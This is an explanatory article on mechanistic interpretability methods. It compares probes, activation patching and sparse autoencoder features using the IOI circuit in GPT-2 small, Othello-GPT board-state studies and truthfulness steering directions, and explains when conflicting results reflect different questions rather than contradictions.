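# When probes, patching and dictionary features give conflicting answers about the same model

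## What each method measures, and when two results conflict

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a neural network arrives at its outputs. They examine the numbers it computes along the way and the weights that produce them. Most of them study transformers, the networks behind GPT, Claude and nearly all other large language models. Safety is one of their motives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one.

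The field's tools fall into three families. A probe reads a property from the network's activations, an intervention changes the activations to see how the output changes, and a learned dictionary breaks the activations into parts that a person can try to name. Two of these tools sometimes give conflicting results on the same model. Whether one of the results must be wrong depends on what each tool measures and the assumptions behind it.

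### Inside a transformer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. This vector starts as a learned embedding of the token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head computes a weight for each earlier token and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current token's vector. An MLP block applies a nonlinear transformation to each token's vector separately. Any vector that the network computes at a given layer and token is called an activation.

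Heads and MLP blocks all add their output to the stream, so the stream after layer $\ell$ is a sum. If one leaves aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $k$ wrote. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final token into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The additive form is convenient for experiments, because a researcher can single out one component's term and delete it or swap it for another.

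### Probes

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on inputs with known labels, such as sentences with positive or negative sentiment, saves the activations at one layer and one token position, and trains the classifier on them without changing the model. A linear probe computes $\hat y = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $g$ turns the weighted sum of its entries, plus a constant, into a prediction. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on inputs it was not trained on.

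A probe's accuracy reflects how the model represents a property only if the probe detects the property itself and not something that goes along with it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may score well because the activations identify the word, from which the category follows, even though the model has no separate representation of grammar at that point. A flexible probe can also score well through its own capacity to fit labels. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels, a difference they called selectivity. Another check is to train the probe on an untrained network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe on a language model with entirely random weights still predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review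 sentences with nontrivial accuracy. A low score is also hard to interpret, since the property may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to read.

A probe that passes all these checks establishes that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. Information is used if altering it inside the model changes the output in the predicted way, which a probe can't test because it alters nothing. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of the difference. The correct label $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model's last internal state is exactly $Z$. The model gives class zero a score of 0 and class one a score of $Z - 2$, which is either $-2$ or $-1$. Class zero therefore wins on every input, so the model is right half the time, while a probe on the internal state would always be right. Switching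 the internal state between 0 and 1 changes the score for class one but never the model's answer, so a claim that the model uses the information has to state which output it means.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this distinction in terms of causal inference, where an estimand is the exact quantity a method is meant to estimate. A probe estimates an association, while an intervention estimates a causal effect. Their running example is refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it, because an earlier layer could hold another concept that influences both these activations and the refusal.

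Amnesic probing uses a linear probe as the starting point for a causal test. A researcher subtracts the activation's component along the probe's direction $w$, then runs the rest of the model on the result. If performance drops, the removed information probably mattered, provided that the removal did not damage anything else. If performance does not drop, Barez and colleagues warn, the information may still be in use, since the model can contain a second copy or reach the same output by another path.

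### Interventions

Activation patching needs two prompts and three runs of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". One run processes the Louvre prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. Another processes the Colosseum prompt, and the model favours "Rome". The last run processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one activation, for example the output of a single MLP block, overwritten with its saved Louvre value. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries something that tells the two landmarks apart. The researcher then repeats the run for every block, or for every layer and token. For a set of components $S$ the method returns

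$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\!\left(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\right),$$

the change in some measure $M$ of the output, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", when the value $\tilde h$ replaces the activations of $S$.

The prompts determine what a patching experiment can find. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model represents the prompt's language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate the components that select which attribute to recall. Patching does not detect components that respond the same way to both prompts, however much they contribute to the answer.

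Ablation removes a component's contribution, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the activation to a vector of zeros. This is simple but somewhat arbitrary, because zero has no special meaning for the later layers, which may rely on the component's average activation as a fixed offset. Mean ablation substitutes the average activation over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the activation from another input, which makes it a form of patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, note that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference inputs and preserve what those inputs have in common. Two researchers who both report ablating head 9 may therefore have removed quite different information.

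To steer a model, a researcher picks a direction in activation space, adds a multiple of it to the residual stream and watches how the model behaves. The direction often comes from a probe or from the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction, so that the activation's projection on it measures the concept and adding it strengthens the concept. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list published counterexamples. They add that a direction which reliably turns refusal on or off may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

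All interventions share a weakness because researchers measure an altered model to draw conclusions about the unaltered one. Those conclusions are sound only if the altered activations resemble those that occur in normal operation and the other components do not take on different roles in response.

### Dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly all entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by a learned direction and adds the results up to rebuild the activation as $\hat h$. Training over a large body of text minimises

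$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large values and many nonzero entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Each entry, with its direction, is a dictionary feature. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes a description. A transcoder is similar but imitates what an MLP block computes, and researchers link transcoder features into attribution graphs of a single prompt.

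For each input, an SAE returns a short list of active features and their strengths. The dictionary as a whole is evaluated by its reconstruction error, and often also by how much the model's performance drops when the reconstructed activations replace the originals. The method assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions, drawn from a set that contains more directions than the activation has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis). Training produces a dictionary even if this assumption is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Joshi and colleagues take a good reconstruction to show that the SAE found one sparse way to describe the activations, and a good label to show that someone can predict when the feature is active. Neither shows that the description is unique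 or that the model uses the feature.

### The indirect object identification task

Researchers intervene on many components together to support claims about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that they say carries out one behaviour. Some teams assemble circuits by hand and others use search algorithms. Researchers usually test a circuit for faithfulness by replacing everything outside it with reference values and comparing the resulting output with the full model's.

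The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In the task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

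Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Previous token heads and induction heads deliver the same signal indirectly, through "went", the token after the first "John". At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads pick up the signal and lower the attention that later heads pay to "John". Three name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name mover heads push against the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight backup name mover heads take over the copying when the regular name movers are knocked out. The account covers only attention heads, and the MLP blocks stayed in place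 throughout, although the model could not do the task once all the MLP blocks after the first layer were removed.

What mean ablation removes depends heavily on the reference set. "Interpretability in the Wild" averaged activations over sentences that used the same templates as its indirect object identification (IOI) sentences but had three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar and removed the repetition. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, because every one of them contains a repeated name.

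### Three ways for results to clash

The results of two experiments can seem to conflict because the experiments address different questions, use different definitions of what is being studied, or lead to incompatible predictions about the same measurable quantity. In the first two cases, both results can be correct. Only the third is a contradiction, in which at least one claim must be false.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where two kinds of patching give different results because they test different things. Denoising copies activations from a prompt that produces the behaviour into a run on a prompt that does not, to see what restores the behaviour. Noising copies in the other direction, to see what breaks it. Suppose a component C responds only if both A and B do. Copying a good A into the bad run achieves nothing because B is still bad, and the same holds for B. Denoising therefore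 finds only C, while noising finds A, B and C, since spoiling any one of them breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of A and B, the pattern reverses, and noising misses both A and B. In the first case, a researcher using denoising might call A irrelevant while one using noising might call it essential. Both would have measured correctly, because denoising tests whether A is enough to restore the behaviour and noising tests whether the behaviour can do without A. For a similar reason, a probe that finds a concept at a layer can be compatible with an ablation there that changes nothing.

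Two tests of the IOI circuit's faithfulness define the circuit differently. Wang and colleagues described it as heads with particular connections between them, but tested it as a set of heads. They mean-ablated every head outside the circuit and recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues point out that this leaves open all connections among the remaining heads, including those not in the circuit diagram. They tested the connections instead, letting information from the sentence travel only along those in the diagram. They also compared the methods of seven circuit papers and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect, such as the ablation value or the token positions, and that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such choices.

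Wang and colleagues also found a strict contradiction in their own results. If the 26 heads were everything that GPT-2 small uses for the task, knocking out the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model should leave the same logit difference in both. The two values stayed close when they knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they built subsets by adding one head at a time to widen the gap, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, against an original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit is therefore incomplete, but it is less clear what is missing. The subsets mixed heads from several classes in no interpretable pattern, and Wang and colleagues left them for later work.

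## The board state in Othello-playing transformers

Othello is played by two players, black and white, on an eight-by-eight board. It begins with two discs of each colour in the centre. A player may only place a disc where it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Because one move can change discs several squares away, a list of moves doesn't show at a glance who holds which square. But a short program can work it out, so researchers who train a model on such lists can compare whatever they read from its activations with the true board.

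Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games, each a list of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Each playable square is one token, and the only training task was to predict the next move. The model never received a board or the rules. On new games its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model whose training data left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

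### A board that only nonlinear probes could read

Li and colleagues then trained probes at every layer to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Always answering "empty" would have given an error rate of 47%. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 11.3% of squares after the first layer and only 1.7% after the seventh, while their error rate on the untrained network stayed above 25%.

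The linear probes score about as well as a probe that could tell which squares were occupied but not which player held them. Occupancy is easy to read because a square stays occupied once its token has appeared in the sequence. Occupied squares make up about 47% of the data, so a probe that identified them perfectly but guessed their colour at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time.

To find out whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose one square, say one with a white disc, and changed the activation $h$ until the nonlinear probe $p_\theta$ reported a black disc there:

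$$h' = h - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(h), B')}{\partial h},$$

where $B'$ is the board they wanted, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from it, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They made this edit at the most recent move in layer 4 and again in every later layer, because each layer also draws on activations that the earlier edit has not touched. In one example they flipped a disc at a single layer, and the probe at the next layer reported the original colour again.

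If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, a successful edit should make those the model's $N$ most probable moves. Li and colleagues counted the illegal moves in the model's top $N$ plus the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the edited model averaged 0.12 such errors, against 2.68 without an edit. On 1,000 other boards, which no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model was therefore using the information that the probes found.

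Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. This was a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, on which steering and dictionary features both depend. The model was small and its hidden state was known, yet it apparently stored and used that state in a form that no set of fixed directions could express.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* but changed the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. They therefore labelled each square "mine" if it held one of that player's discs, "yours" if it held one of the opponent's, and "empty" otherwise. A disc that is not flipped switches between "mine" and "yours" after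 every move.

The idea came from a neuron in layer 5 that Nanda had noticed. It was active when one particular square was white and another black on odd-numbered moves, and when those colours were swapped on even-numbered moves. With the new labels, a linear probe was enough to decode the board state. These are the error rates in per cent after each layer; the first three columns of rates are from Li and colleagues, and the last is 100 minus the accuracies that Nanda and colleagues reported.

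| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty, untrained network | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

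The linear probe with the new labels has a lower error rate than the nonlinear probe with the old ones at every layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained another model of the same size and got error rates within 0.1 percentage points of the last column throughout. Their linear probes with black and white labels were wrong on 24% to 25% of squares.

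Nanda and colleagues also simplified editing the board by replacing the repeated gradient steps with a single addition at each layer, $h' = h + \alpha w$, where $w$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, against 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors, against 0.11 for the gradient method.

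The attention heads gave separate evidence for the new labels. Some heads attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's, so their attention alternates from one move to the next. Hazineh and colleagues saw the same pattern in their model, even in a single-layer version.

### One square worked through

A single occupied square shows how the labels produced the conflict. Let $c = +1$ if its disc is black and $-1$ if it is white. Let $p = +1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. Suppose the model stores $p$ along one direction and $r = c \times p$ along another, so $r = +1$ means "mine" and $r = -1$ means "yours".

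| Disc ($c$) | To move ($p$) | Stored value ($r$) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, $+1$ | black, $+1$ | $+1$ | mine |
| black, $+1$ | white, $-1$ | $-1$ | yours |
| white, $-1$ | black, $+1$ | $-1$ | yours |
| white, $-1$ | white, $-1$ | $+1$ | mine |

A linear probe for colour computes a score $ar + bp + d$ and answers "black" if the score is positive and "white" if it is negative. The two black cases require

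$$a + b + d > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + d > 0,$$

and adding these gives $d > 0$. The two white cases require

$$-a + b + d < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a - b + d < 0,$$

and adding these gives $d < 0$. No choice of $a$, $b$ and $d$ satisfies all four conditions. In practice the result is worse than one missed case in four. If the four cases are equally common, $c$ has no correlation with either $r$ or $p$, and the usual training procedure for a linear probe ends with both weights at zero and a fifty-fifty guess.

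A probe with two hidden units solves the problem exactly. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero,

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(r + p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-r - p) - 1.$$

If $r$ and $p$ are equal, one of the first two terms is 2 and the other is 0, so the result is $+1$. If they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is $-1$. Probing linearly for "mine" against "yours" is much easier, since the probe only needs weight 1 on $r$ and weight 0 on $p$.

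Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes in the original experiment had learned something like this formula, in which case the nonlinearity would belong to the probe and not the model. The example also suggests that both kinds of edit worked because the player to move is fixed at the moment of the edit, which makes changing the disc's colour equivalent to reversing $r$.

### Absence or the wrong label

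All the measurements that Li and colleagues reported are still valid, but they were wrong to conclude from the failure of linear probes for black and white that the model has no linear representation of the board. That conclusion assumes that the model represents discs as black or white. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". People describe an Othello board by colour, but the rules are the same for both players, so a model that plays both sides can use one set of computations if it stores whether each disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent.

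A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that something is absent. If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, and also does much better than it does on an untrained network, the information is there in some form. Splitting the data can then reveal the form. Nanda trained linear probes for black and white only on moves where black was about to play, and they were almost perfect. The directions for white's moves were nearly the reverse of those for black's. This is expected from the example, because $c = r$ when $p = +1$ and $c = -r$ when $p = -1$. However, a researcher has to guess which variable to split on. In Othello, whose turn it is is an obvious candidate, but in a language model there may be thousands of candidates.

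Whether a representation counts as linear depends on which quantity the researcher is looking for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, while someone who thinks squared distance is the natural quantity, since it appears in Newton's law, would call it linear. With enough freedom to choose the label, a researcher could make almost anything linear. The case for "mine" and "yours" is stronger because the label is simple, it matches the rules of the game, and adding its direction to the model's activations changes the model's moves as the rules predict.

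### Accurate probes where edits have no effect

Hazineh and colleagues raised another conflict in the same paper that confirmed the new labels. To find out at which layers the model uses the board, they edited one layer at a time. They took a game and two possible next moves, which lead to different boards. They ran the model on one of these, changed the activation at the chosen layer so that the linear probe's output matched the other board, and measured how closely the model's output scores then resembled its scores for that other board. They averaged over 50 games.

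The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they seemed to have no effect on the next move, although the linear probes there were wrong on only 0.5% of squares, about their lowest error rate. Edits also did not change the moves of a model with only one layer, although the probes read the board about as well there as they did after the first layer of the deeper models. A model with four layers and a single head per layer behaved like the large one.

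These findings are compatible because whatever a layer writes stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe can still read the board after the last component that uses it. Hazineh and colleagues propose that the board is complete by the middle layers and that the model then uses it to compute moves. An edit at layer 8 comes too late to affect that computation. It can change the output only through the final conversion into scores, which need not be sensitive to a direction for "C4 is mine".

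Nanda and colleagues also found that the model's predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers may survive alongside the edit, or that later layers may undo it.

Late in the game, even the middle layers are a less reliable guide. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right and the earliest at which the model's leading moves were all legal. From about move 30 on, the legal moves often appeared before the correct board did, which shouldn't happen if the model works out its moves from the complete board. The pattern held even when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal. Yet when they edited the model's representation of the board in positions after move 30, its moves still changed as they should, with 0.112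 errors against 1.988 without an edit.

Their explanation is that the model has more than one way to find legal moves. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so early layers could identify most legal moves with a rough rule, and later layers could use the board to refine the result. A researcher who tested only positions late in the game might conclude that the model ignores the board, because legal moves appear in earlier layers than the board does, or that it depends on the board, because editing the board representation changes its predictions, and either conclusion would be partly right.

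### Dictionary features for single squares

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so a bad choice of labels can't affect their training. In early 2024, researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on layer 6 of an Othello model. They then checked which of the 192 combinations of square and state (64 squares, each empty, own or enemy) had a feature with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that the feature is more active on a random board where the square has that state than on a random board where it does not. Linear probes passed this threshold for 180 of the 192 combinations, all except the 12 for the four central squares. SAE features passed it for only 9, all of them for empty squares. The total rose to 33 of 180 after the researchers tried earlier layers and let the encoder and decoder have separate weights.

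One objection was that the model was poor. It had much less training than the original Othello-GPT, it predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, and even linear probes on it had a 10% error rate. The model's quality is unlikely to be the main explanation, because another team trained SAEs on layer 6 of the original model and got very similar results.

Other critics questioned whether single squares are the right unit of analysis. By layer 6, the model may rely more on patterns that make a move legal than on the state of each square. One feature seemed to be active when all five squares from F2 to F6 were white, which is easy to interpret but does not work as a detector for any one square.

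The sparsity penalty also pushes an SAE towards such combinations. Suppose two squares are often "mine" at the same time, and the model represents this by adding two orthogonal unit vectors, $u$ and $v$. An SAE with a separate feature for each square reconstructs $u + v$ with two activations of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with one combined feature in the direction $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same vector with one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Because the second penalty is lower, training can produce a dictionary that splits the board differently from the model.

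Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested whether the board state was spread across the features. They trained more than 500 SAEs on layer 6 of the original Othello-GPT and scored them in two ways. They used only positions where white was about to move. This removes the parity problem because "white" and "mine" then mean the same thing.

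Their coverage score is high when an SAE has a single good feature for each combination of square and colour. For each combination, they found the feature that classified it best, then averaged these features' F1 scores. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a feature is right when active with the share of cases it catches. Their board reconstruction score allows features to combine. They took every feature that was right at least 95% of the time about some square when active, predicted the board from all of these together, and compared the prediction with the true board.

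| Method (best Othello score) | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low coverage score fits the finding of 9 out of 180. The high reconstruction score shows that most of the board could still be recovered from the features, so the earlier result largely reflected how the SAE divided up the information. The SAE's score of 0.95 was still below the linear probe's 0.99, which Karvonen and colleagues take as a sign that SAEs miss some of what the model encodes. The gap was wider in a chess model, where the best SAE reached 0.85 and the linear probe 0.98. They caution that other ways of recovering a board from features might give different results.

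Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) judge SAEs more favourably in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*. They state that SAEs give more robust and better separated insights into Othello-GPT than linear probes, which they think mainly detect whatever helps classification. They trained ten SAEs from different random starting points, took the 50 best features from each with an AUROC above 0.7, and mapped the squares those features matched. These maps were clearly structured, with corners and edges prominent in layer 1 and more central squares in layers 2 and 4. For the probes, they counted how many MLP neurons pointed in roughly the same direction as the probe's "mine" direction for each square, and these maps looked scattered.

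This comparison can't show that SAEs did better, because one map displays how well features classify squares and the other displays how many individual neurons line up with a probe. A probe could classify every square perfectly even if no single neuron lined up with it. The AUROC threshold of 0.7 is also much more lenient than the 0.9 in the earlier experiment. Accuracy is the only measure that Du and colleagues report for probes alone, and it improved over the layers, as in previous work. Researchers who compare SAEs with probes on language tasks usually score both on the same detection problem, as Karvonen and colleagues did for the board.

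### Several games in one model

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, studied what happens when one model learns two sets of rules. They trained transformers on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant, with 20 million games of each. In the NoMidFlip variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. They then trained separate linear probes for each game and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

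For ordinary Othello and DelFlank the similarity was only about 0.67, which might suggest that the model keeps two partly separate boards. But when Chawla and colleagues edited the board in one game with the directions they had found for the other, the edits worked nearly as well as those made with the matching probe, which suggests a shared board.

Edits can succeed despite a similarity of 0.67 because a vector with that similarity to another has two-thirds of its length along it, so a strong push in one direction is also a considerable push in the other. Chawla and colleagues added the vectors at all eight layers with a scaling factor of 5, which they acknowledge may over-intervene. Their result shows that either set of directions can control the board, but not that the two sets are equivalent under a weaker edit. The other evidence for a shared board is that a single rotation of all the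 directions in a layer raised the similarity between the ordinary and DelFlank probes above 0.90 in most layers, compared with about 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way.

If the board is shared, the model must still tell the games apart. This is hard for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip because many lists of moves are legal in both but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that the model distinguishes them using the MLP block in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the MLP block in layer 5. The layer 4 block writes a signal almost exclusively for squares that differ between the two games. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one game, 48% normally went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering these three components in one direction raised that share to 68%, and steering them in the other lowered it to 1%. Steering a different head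 in layer 5 left it at the baseline. An experiment confined to positions that are the same in both games would have missed this mechanism.

DelFlank also provides a case where a poor probe score does seem to mean that the board representation is absent. The DelFlank probes read the board very accurately on random DelFlank games, so their labels and linear form were adequate. On lists of moves that are legal in both DelFlank and ordinary Othello, their accuracy in layer 5 fell to about 67%, while the ordinary Othello probes reached about 99%. Chawla and colleagues estimate that only about 19 of the 20 million DelFlank games are still legal under both sets of rules by move 10, so such lists almost never come from DelFlank in training. The model apparently represents the ordinary Othello board, and its representation of the DelFlank board degrades. When they steered layer 2 towards DelFlank,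 the DelFlank probe's accuracy in layer 5 recovered to 77.4%, so the low score reflected the early layers' selection of ordinary Othello.

All these linear probes learn a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and state, treating the combinations as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg dropped that assumption in 2026 with tensor product probes. In a tensor product representation, the vector for "C4 is mine" is the product of a vector for the square C4 and a vector for the state "mine", so it shares a factor with the vectors for "C4 is yours" and "F6 is mine". They argue that the directions found by ordinary linear probes have this structure too. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recovered Othello-GPT's board with probes of this kind and with SAE features.

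### Random games and championship games

Nearly everything above concerns models trained on random legal moves. Li and colleagues also trained a model on championship games, but had only about 140,000 of them. Cao and colleagues describe a test by Vafa and colleagues that distinguishes the two kinds of model. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that tracks the board should then allow the same next moves. The model trained on random games treated such positions alike, but the one trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of the championship model's moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games.

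Cao and colleagues infer that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and have a board state that probes can read almost perfectly, while relying on memorised patterns in the sequences. But the championship model that Li and colleagues trained was some way from perfect on both measures. Its most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the nonlinear probes were wrong on at least 9.4% of squares at every layer, against 1.7% at the best layer of the model trained on random games. Labelling squares black and white instead of "mine" and "yours" is unlikely to explain this difference, since a nonlinear probe can work out the colours from "mine", "yours" and the player to move, and the same kind of probe did so in the other model. The higher error was probably an early sign that the championship model tracked the board less well.

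## Truthfulness: the best detector is not the best lever

The direction that best detects truthfulness in a language model can be a poor choice for changing the model's answers. Researchers often train a probe for a concept such as truthfulness and then steer the model along the direction the probe has learned. This approach worked in Othello-GPT, where the direction a linear probe used to read a board square also worked for editing that square.

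Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, the removal test described earlier, in 2021. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information it detects. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, released in 2023 and published in 2024) compared several directions for truth, including the difference between the model's average activations on true and on false statements. This direction classified statements about as well as other probes did, but interventions along it had more effect on the model's outputs.

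Two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can also use quite different directions. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, sorted a model's errors on medical questions into three types, once with trained probes and once with differences between average activations. The accuracies were 51.2% and 51.5%, yet the cosine similarity between the two sets of directions was only 0.23 to 0.54.

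### Two directions from the same activations

Take two classes of input, such as true and false statements, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the model's average activations on them. The mean difference is $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. It ignores how much activations vary among inputs of the same class. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$ records that variation. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number in the activation, and the other entries show which numbers rise and fall together. The Fisher discriminant uses this matrix to correct the mean difference:

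$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu .$$

The discriminant is the direction with the highest ratio of variance between the classes to variance within them. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the projection onto this direction. In that case, logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds the same direction if it has enough data.

An activation with only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, shows how far apart the two directions can be. Suppose that both have variance 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.9, and that the classes differ by 1 in their average $x$ and not at all in their average $y$. Then

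$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean difference scores an input by $x$ alone. The class averages are one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 for Gaussian classes. The discriminant scores an input by $x - 0.9y$. Although $y$ alone carries no information about the class, it shares most of the noise in $x$, so subtracting $0.9y$ cancels much of that noise. The class averages stay 1 apart while the standard deviation drops from 1 to $\sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.44$, which raises the AUROC to about 0.95. The discriminant's direction is 42 degrees from the mean difference.

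In steering, adding the mean difference, $(1, 0)$, to activations from the lower class shifts their average to that of the higher class. Raising $x$ by the same amount along the discriminant means adding $(1, -0.9)$, which also lowers $y$ by 0.9. Since $x$ and $y$ normally rise and fall together, the later layers then get a combination of values that seldom occurs. If $y$ encodes some other property, steering along the discriminant changes that property too.

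Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described the relation between the two directions in 2014, in work on brain imaging. They showed that multiplying a linear classifier's weights by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern that the classifier detects. The covariance of all activations, $\Sigma_h$, combines the variation within the classes with the variation between them, so $\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$, where $\pi$ is the share of inputs in the higher class. Multiplying this by the discriminant gives

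$$\Sigma_h w = c\,\Delta\mu, \qquad c = 1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,w^\top\Delta\mu .$$

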